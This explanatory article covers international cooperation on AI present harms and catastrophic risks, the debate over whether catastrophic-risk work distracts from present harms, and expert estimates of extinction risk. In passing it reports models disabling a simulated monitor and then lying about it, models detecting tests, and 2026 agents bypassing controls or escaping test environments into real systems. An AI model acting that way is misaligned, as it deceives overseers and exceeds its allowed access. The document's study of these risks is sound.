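# International cooperation on catastrophic AI risks and present harms

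## What are present harms and catastrophic risks, and why do both cross borders?

Countries cooperate through agreements, shared research and joint institutions to try to limit the damage that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Criminals already use AI to defraud people, fabricate sexual images of them and break into computer systems. Many researchers also fear that more capable AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone start a pandemic or by escaping human control. No such catastrophe has happened, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is.

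A present harm, which many writers call a near-term harm, is damage that AI systems are already causing to people, organisations or institutions. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of very widespread, severe damage that is hard to reverse. The extreme case is existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Worries about catastrophe mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them.

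Authors differ on whether to separate catastrophic from existential risks. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but humanity eventually recovers, as it did from the 1918 influenza pandemic. They reserve "existential" for outcomes with no recovery. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the World Internet Conference, put both in a single category and set no numerical threshold. Grey and Segerie hold that prevention is the only adequate response to existential risks, because survivors of a pandemic can build better defences against the next one, but an existential catastrophe would leave no second chance.

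### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Governments can sort these problems by whether the harm has occurred, how severe it is, whether it is reversible, and how certain the evidence is. These properties are more informative for them than date, which people often use instead.

| Example | Has it occurred? | How severe is it? | Is it reversible? | How certain is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
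| Fraud with a cloned voice | Yes | Serious for the victim | Partly, where a bank can recover the money | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |
| Sexual deepfake of a real person | Yes | Often devastating for the victim | Rarely in full, since copies persist | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |
| Pandemic that someone starts with AI help | No known case | Possibly millions of deaths | Societies could recover | Capability tests and expert judgement |
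| Lasting loss of human control over AI | No | Up to human extinction | Perhaps not at all | Laboratory experiments, theory, divided experts |

The size of a harm and whether it can be undone do not depend on when it happens. A sexual deepfake of one teenager does not threaten a country, but it may be impossible to undo. A pandemic could kill millions and still leave a civilisation able to rebuild.

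Timing also doesn't reliably separate present harms from catastrophic risks, because some present harms build up slowly. Qiao and colleagues describe a school experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils, some of whom had an AI tutor that would simply give them answers. These pupils did better in mathematics practice, but after the researchers took the tutor away, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than pupils who had never used AI. If such a loss persists, its full effect will appear over a working life.

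It is unsafe to assume that catastrophic AI risks are long-term, because AI models are completing longer tasks. The research organisation METR tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. That length keeps growing in the METR data that Qiao and colleagues reproduce, although METR cautions that its estimates beyond 16 hours are highly uncertain. Completing long tasks is not itself catastrophic, and the trend does not show when a catastrophe might occur.

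### Present harms

Fraud is the clearest case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit, describes executives who approved transfers of millions to impostors, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to a voice they took for a relative's. In one experiment it cites, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Qiao and colleagues note that since April 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns in which attackers used AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials and tried to gain access to accounts, information or money.

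AI-generated sexual images are a second well-documented harm, and the victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.2 million child victims of sexualised deepfakes across 11 countries of the global South. It also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that looks for child abuse material online, which assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025. These figures measure different things, and only the last counts material that someone examined.

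Cyberattacks come third. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people involved only in the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues see strong evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks. They are much less sure that AI has made attacks more frequent or more damaging overall, because an attack that used AI might have happened without it.

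Chatbots can also cause unintended harm. Some tend to agree with their users, and the United Nations panel links this flattery to severe mental health incidents, some fatal. Families have sued over several suicides, but their claims about what caused each death remain allegations, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on fraud.

The most widely used running tally comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, through its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Qiao and colleagues took these totals from it:

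| Period | Records | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2,700 | about 225 |
| 2025 | about 4,600 | about 380 |
| January to August 2026 | over 4,600 | over 575 |

This total depends partly on news coverage, so its rise by half in a year does not show that AI harm grew by half. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor detects AI incidents using a news-tracking service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Software sorts the records automatically. The total therefore changes with the number of journalists interested in AI and with how the system collects stories. It also includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm, and a record of one embarrassing video counts the same as a record of a large data theft.

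The count also relies on media reports, which probably capture only a small subset of incidents because many never become public, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page. Victims of fraud and sexual abuse often keep silent out of embarrassment or fear. The monitor uses international news outlets, so it would probably miss a mobile-money scam in an East African language. Media attention also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorted the reports into 14 themes and found coverage rising for some, intermittent for others, and declining for the rest. The totals show that reported cases are numerous and increasing, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm. A government that wanted one would have to survey its population.

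### Catastrophic risks

Because catastrophic AI harms have not happened, the evidence about their risk comes from tests of what models can do, experiments on how they behave, and expert judgement. Policymakers may have to decide before this evidence is clear, a problem that both scientific assessments call the evidence dilemma.

In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Early studies had found little or no difference between people using AI and people using only the internet. A more recent study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help, but it used harmless stand-in tasks because law and ethics prevent researchers from testing the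 real ones. Bengio and colleagues also report the counter-argument that an attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. The United Nations panel concluded in July 2026 that AI is progressively lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

The change is easier to measure in computer security. In CyberGym, a test in which an AI system must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. A model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software. Mozilla engineers with access to such a model fixed 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

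Loss of control is the most disputed danger. Bengio and colleagues use the term for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Three things would have to come together:

- AI systems able to undermine human control, for example by hiding what they do or copying themselves to other computers;
- a propensity to use those abilities against people's intentions;
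- a setting that gives them the access to do so, such as a power grid or a cloud computing platform.

Experiments have produced parts of the first two. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Leading models can often recognise when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. Some experts consider human extinction in this way plausible. Others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

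In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, partly because the systems could not work alone for long. Their evidence was from before December 2025. METR later measured AI systems completing longer tasks, which weakens the point about working alone but not the whole judgement.

During safety and security tests in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) entered real outside systems. Qiao and colleagues describe an OpenAI case in which a model bypassed its controls and affected real infrastructure, and cases at Anthropic in which models got out through a gap in a badly configured test environment. None of these cases was loss of control in the strict sense, but they show that a model under test can reach outside systems, either by bypassing its controls or through ordinary human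 error in the set-up. The intrusions were also present harms to the systems' owners, so present harms and catastrophic risks overlap.

Methods for preventing more serious harm are weak. According to the United Nations panel, nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems or a scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's findings, panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm as capabilities grow. The lack of a guarantee does not establish how likely such harm is, and the risk could be small. The panel's assessment is also not independent of the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chairs that report too, some other experts worked on both, and the panel cites it repeatedly.

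### Why one country cannot handle either alone

A fraudster in one country can use a model from a second, running on servers in a third, to rob someone in a fourth. The police in the victim's country may lack the power to act in the other three. Strict national rules offer limited protection because a company can move to a country with looser ones. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it without oversight, and no government can recall it. A dangerous model or an engineered virus would also spread across borders.

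Most governments also have no authority over the companies that develop the leading AI models. The United Nations panel cites figures showing that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had 15%. The panel also cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. These countries can still prosecute local criminals, make their banks check large transfers and teach people that a familiar voice may be faked, but they cannot test a frontier model before release or order changes to it.

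Washington and Beijing have that power, but each has a reason to hesitate to use it. Bengio and colleagues point out that safety measures can slow a country's AI development, so governments may be less willing to adopt them if they think others are not taking comparable measures. Companies face the same pressure from their competitors, and people outside the company bear much of the damage when a product goes wrong.

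AI safety is largely what economists call a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not that country paid for it. Each country is therefore tempted to pay too little. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten countries can each spend $10 million on tests that catch dangerous flaws in AI models, and that every $10 million spent saves each of the ten $3 million in damage. If all ten pay, each receives $30 million of protection and is $20 million better off. If one country free-rides while the other nine pay, it receives $27 million of protection for nothing, which is better still. But if every government acts on this reasoning, nobody pays and each country forgoes the $20 million.

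Real cases differ from this calculation. A very large economy would suffer a large share of any worldwide damage, so it might find the tests worth funding by itself. Some safety work pays for itself because customers prefer products that behave as intended. Research can succeed with only a few countries paying, since other laboratories can use a better test once one has devised it. But money is not always what is missing. A single country that lets a developer release a dangerous model can undo the caution of all the others. Few governments would have to agree on restraint, because frontier developers are mostly in two countries, but those two are rivals.

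International cooperation has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list limits on national sovereignty, fewer chances to try out different rules, and slow negotiations. These drawbacks matter most for harms a country can handle alone, such as much local fraud, and least for risks where one country's lapse could harm everyone.

Several bodies already bring governments, scientists or companies together on these problems:

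- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations body of 40 scientists and experts who assess evidence on non-military AI.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the United Nations forum where governments discuss AI, with a first session set for Geneva in July 2026.
- The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring scientific review with advisers whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated.
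- The AI summits are meetings of governments and companies, so far at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026).
- The AI Safety Institutes Network links AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks.
- The OECD develops common definitions and reporting standards for AI incidents and runs the incident monitor.
- The European Union is a bloc of 27 countries whose AI Act places heavier duties on riskier uses of AI.
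- The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that convenes companies, researchers and officials.
- The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings at which scientists from China, the West and elsewhere issue joint statements on AI risks.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association of leading AI developers.

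## Does work on catastrophic risk draw attention away from present harms?

Many researchers who study present harms object to the time that governments and international bodies spend on catastrophic AI risks. They argue that attention, public money and legislators' time are limited, so a government that spends them on a machine takeover that may never happen has less left for people AI has already harmed. If this "distraction argument" is right, countries that prepare together for catastrophe do less for those people as a result.

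People were arguing about this before ChatGPT. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The dispute grew in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the 2021 paper on language models known as "Stochastic Parrots", replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They also objected that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from the companies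 that build AI systems to the systems themselves. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and take responsibility for what their products do.

Other critics have broadened the charge. Alex Hanna and Bender, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, accuse corporate laboratories of using poor research to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The AI Now Institute, in *The AGI Mythology*, argues that enthusiasts and doomsayers both reinforce the same picture of an all-powerful AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related criticism from the global South, and questions why the fears of wealthy countries should rank first when misinformation had done damage in Kenya before today's language models existed.

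The strongest form of the argument allows that catastrophe is possible. The same article reports that a British House of Lords committee could not rule out catastrophic risks but warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate ones, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. That position depends only on attention being limited and on governments knowing more about present harms than about catastrophic ones. Present harms have identifiable victims and some known remedies, whereas nobody has shown what would reliably prevent a loss of control. Critics who call the danger imaginary have more to prove, and the 2026 cases in which AI agents entered real outside systems during tests have made their claim harder to defend.

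The argument combines three claims that need different evidence: that talk of catastrophe makes the public worry less about present harms, that it displaces money and laws that would address those harms, and that it serves the interests of AI companies.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

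The study had four groups. Three read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

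If the distraction argument were right about the public, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate risks lower. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines, with p-values corrected for testing many hypotheses in the last column. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
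|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
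| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The exception was the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, which is what we would expect if the headlines distracted people, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The drop did not reappear in Study 3, a larger experiment in which each participant rated every statement. However, Study 3 had no British participants, so it was not an exact repeat.

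Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Because they were so much more concerned about immediate harms, a few alarming headlines seem unlikely to make people stop thinking about fraud or bias.

But the experiments have limits. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. The participants came from an online survey panel in two rich English-speaking countries, and although the researchers balanced the panel for gender and ideology, it was not a random sample of either population. The rating scale is probably the most serious limitation, because a participant can rate every risk nine out of ten, whereas a finance ministry has to divide a limited budget among them.

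### Money and laws

Even if the public stays concerned about present harms, governments may shift money and legislative time away from them. Voters may worry about deepfakes as much as ever while their government hires its new AI staff to study bioweapons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

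Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* concludes that political energy gathers around speculative future systems. It cites the taskforce that became Britain's AI Security Institute, whose mandate centres on extreme risks, and the part of the European Union's AI Act that covers systemic risks from the largest models. The European example is weak because, as the essay acknowledges, the Act also tries to regulate present harms. The British example is better, but it is evidence of displacement only if the institute's money or staff would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.

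Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give the most careful analysis of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. They reconstruct it with two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies frame discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these four effects distract from present harms. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

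Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence on legislation mostly from the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it ignored smaller models that might do as much damage. Swoboda and colleagues also cite data showing that Google searches on AI ethics held steady or grew as existential risk became prominent, and that organisations working on present harms kept their funding. In 2021, for example, the Ford Foundation granted $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, a few months after the pause letter, the foundation granted it $1.33 million over three years.

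This evidence is enough to reject the claim that catastrophic risk has taken over the whole agenda, but not to show that work on present harms lost nothing. Even a vetoed bill uses legislators' time, one of the resources in dispute, and funding for present harms might have grown faster without the competition. The evidence also ends in 2024, so it misses the narrower law on frontier models that Newsom signed in 2025. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so critics may want independent confirmation.

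Swoboda and colleagues write that attention is not always zero-sum and that interest in one AI risk can raise interest in others, but they concede that some distraction is possible in principle and in practice. In their example from inside a laboratory, someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that this does nothing to reduce the risk they care about.

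They also accept that Britain's 2023 summit emphasised existential risk, and defend this by comparing it to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others. This defence works for harms a country can deal with at home, such as a biased welfare system, but less well for fraud and sexual deepfakes, because the criminals, servers and victims are often in different countries.

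### Company interests

The claim about companies has several versions. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argued that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations, attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) contends that stories about human-level AI and national competition hide how much a few firms dominate the market. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that companies tell frightening stories because they are free advertising. Its evidence comes from system cards, which companies publish voluntarily to describe a model's tests and failures. The card for OpenAI's GPT-4 told an alarming story about the model without mentioning that people had prompted it and intervened.

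Critics apply the same reasoning to calls for restraint. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and a writer at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dismissed such statements as a way to manufacture public trust.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that warnings about catastrophic risk cause investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They add that powerful industries have usually played down their dangers, as tobacco and energy companies did. Former OpenAI staff alleged in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns with regulators, which would be odd if it wanted to advertise the dangers of its technology. Warnings can also embarrass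 a company because, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes, the obvious response is to ask why it is racing to build the technology.

The companies probably gain something when they look responsible, or when a debate about the future replaces a rule about the present. Swoboda and colleagues agree that a company could distract people if it talked only about abstract future systems and explicitly played down current harms. In 2023 executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments on the most significant risks. Hanna and Bender call these commitments toothless, which is a fair complaint. But a warning can be correct even if it benefits the person who gives it, and the United Nations panel, which sells no AI, has reached similar conclusions about how weak the methods of control are.

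### The reverse worry

Some researchers fear instead that attention to present harms crowds out preparation for catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises the *Nature* editorial on these grounds. The paper's title sums up the principle that the larger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before it deserves serious attention. Pointing to real and pressing short-term risks does not settle how to treat the larger one.

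This worry has some basis in politics. Victims of fraud vote and complain, but a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims. Hoes and Gilardi's participants already ranked existential risks as less likely than present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, people who want money spent on catastrophic risk can expect little help from the public.

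Both worries can be justified in different places. The 2023 summit focused more on catastrophic risks, while California's 2024 legislation focused more on present harms. A firm answer would need records of how agencies moved staff and money when a new risk came onto the agenda, but the studies so far rely mostly on attitudes, search data and examples.

### A badly drawn division

Several researchers reply that the two camps have divided the subject in the wrong place. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that each camp has a practical reason to read the other's work. Policies and collaborations that begin with today's problems may shape how countries handle much more capable AI, and people who work on today's problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who look further ahead.

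Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, find four separate questions behind the two labels:

- **Capabilities:** does the work concern today's AI or much more advanced AI?
- **Impacts:** does it concern effects now or effects far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it cover effects of any size or only very large ones?

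Each answer is a matter of degree, and a project can combine them in a way that fits neither camp's label. For example, research on whether today's algorithms could entrench inequality for generations concerns current capabilities but distant impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected such topics because the labels make them easy to overlook.

The labels also lead people to argue against claims their opponents do not rely on. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, replying to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not close, but Bostrom's case did not depend on its being close. Their actual disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. Describing that disagreement accurately does not resolve it, but evidence about research progress could change it.

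### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

A more ambitious reply is that present harms may be one of the routes to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse.

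Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with an imagined world in 2040:

1. Personalised propaganda and fabricated evidence spread until people no longer share a way of checking what is true.
2. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack power grids.
3. Governments expand surveillance, people censor themselves, and trust in institutions falls.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and world trade has split into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc.
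5. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once.
6. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Faults in other AI systems spread the damage to hospitals and communications.
7. Governments are too busy at home to act together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may not recover.

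The early steps in the scenario make the later ones worse. A society with working institutions and some mutual trust might get through a very bad blackout, but by then propaganda has weakened the trust people would need to organise a recovery, and the split in world trade has weakened the links between governments.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis becomes a global one. The pandemic does illustrate that speed, but it is a poor example of permanent damage because most economies recovered. Her scenario also depends heavily on its fifth step, a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents. Such an attack would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so a reader could fairly object that the scenario contains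 an unacknowledged decisive event.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason to build monitoring systems and computer simulations, but acknowledges that researchers still lack methods for identifying dangerous thresholds or calculating the probabilities. The scenario therefore shows how a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that harms from existing AI may worsen other existential risks even if AI never causes a catastrophe by itself.

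Governments would need different institutions for the two kinds of risk, and a country that wanted both would have to fund each set. Kasirzadeh compares controls on decisive risks to those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do.

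### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can also cooperate without settling this dispute. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do and leave aside why. Such agreements suit cases where the practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute won't be settled soon. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what they have achieved between countries.

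Stix and Maas suggest norms for publishing AI research that someone could misuse. Some people may support these norms because criminals exploit vulnerable people, and others because open publication could later put dangerous systems in anyone's hands. They also propose joint work on military AI, on disinformation and on limiting how authorities can steer what people see and believe. How far each measure would help with both present harms and catastrophic risk has to be assessed separately.

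Stix and Maas cite historical cases as evidence that a united front helps. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, and their work prepared the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, feuded publicly in 2003, which Stix and Maas consider a missed opportunity to shape policy. Two or three chosen cases can't establish a rule, and the treaty had other causes, but the missile case is encouraging because it involved rival countries.

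Stix and Maas acknowledge that such an agreement can break without warning, because the parties never worked out where their interests differ. It can also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. The worst outcome is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything and hides the dispute. They recommend tying the agreement to a specific measure, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

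### When resources are fixed

Even a specific measure that both camps support leaves open how to divide resources. Suppose both supported a government testing institute with ten engineers, and two products arrive in the same week. One is a frontier model that might help a novice make a pathogen, and the other is a voice-cloning service that might let anyone imitate a stranger's daughter. Testing either properly would take all ten engineers, so the institute can properly test only one before both products are on sale.

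The institute's supporters agreed that it should exist but didn't say why, and the director needs their reasons to choose between harms. She has to know how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, whether another body could catch it, and how much weight to give a possible disaster against a nearly certain injury.

Kasirzadeh's account gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about present harms that weaken institutions, such as mass disinformation or attacks on power grids. A teenager depicted in a sexual deepfake also needs help, but the account gives them less reason to help her, because the harm to her may do nothing to bring a civilisation closer to collapse.

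## How can governments plan for a catastrophe whose probability nobody can measure?

A government could survey the public to estimate how often criminals clone voices. For the probability of an AI catastrophe, it would find only opinions, and experts' estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

### Estimates of the risk

The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 edition asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports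 that, across several versions of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. These answers are three years old and are a weak guide to how researchers see today's models.

A different group can give a very different answer. At a public event at Harvard, the median reply to nearly the same question fell between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to attend an event on AI and extinction probably worry about it more than most people do.

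Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published polls, and 18% of their explanations did refer to surveys, experts or forecasters. An official who consulted several chatbots could therefore get the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people.

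O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain they are. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use. These results are useful evidence about priorities, though fewer than 8% of the people invited responded. They don't contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation.

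Forecasting studies define the event more precisely. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) in May and June 2026. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds.

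| Source | What AI would cause | By when | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | Deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | The same | 2050 | 1% if slow, 5% if rapid |
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | The same | 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
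| MIT | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |

The two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Combined with their 62% estimate, this makes the chance by 2031 roughly 15%. The MIT experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and their catastrophes are mostly more severe than LEAP's event. If those risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe by then would be about 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied total is lower. MIT also counted intangible catastrophes, such as the collapse of democratic norms, and reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas LEAP reported medians. Even allowing for these differences, a finance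 minister who read both studies would not know which estimate to plan around.

Staff at AI developers have given some of the highest figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports this figure alongside two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger was talking about future systems and called the risk from existing models "low", according to a BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). These researchers see unreleased work, so their views deserve attention, but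 their figures are personal judgements about different questions.

These numbers express how strongly people believe that a catastrophe will happen. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody can count AI catastrophes, and averaging a thousand beliefs does not turn them into a measurement. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, so it is unclear how well their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100. Grey and Segerie list individual estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They note that people mean different things by "doom" and that no objective probability is available.

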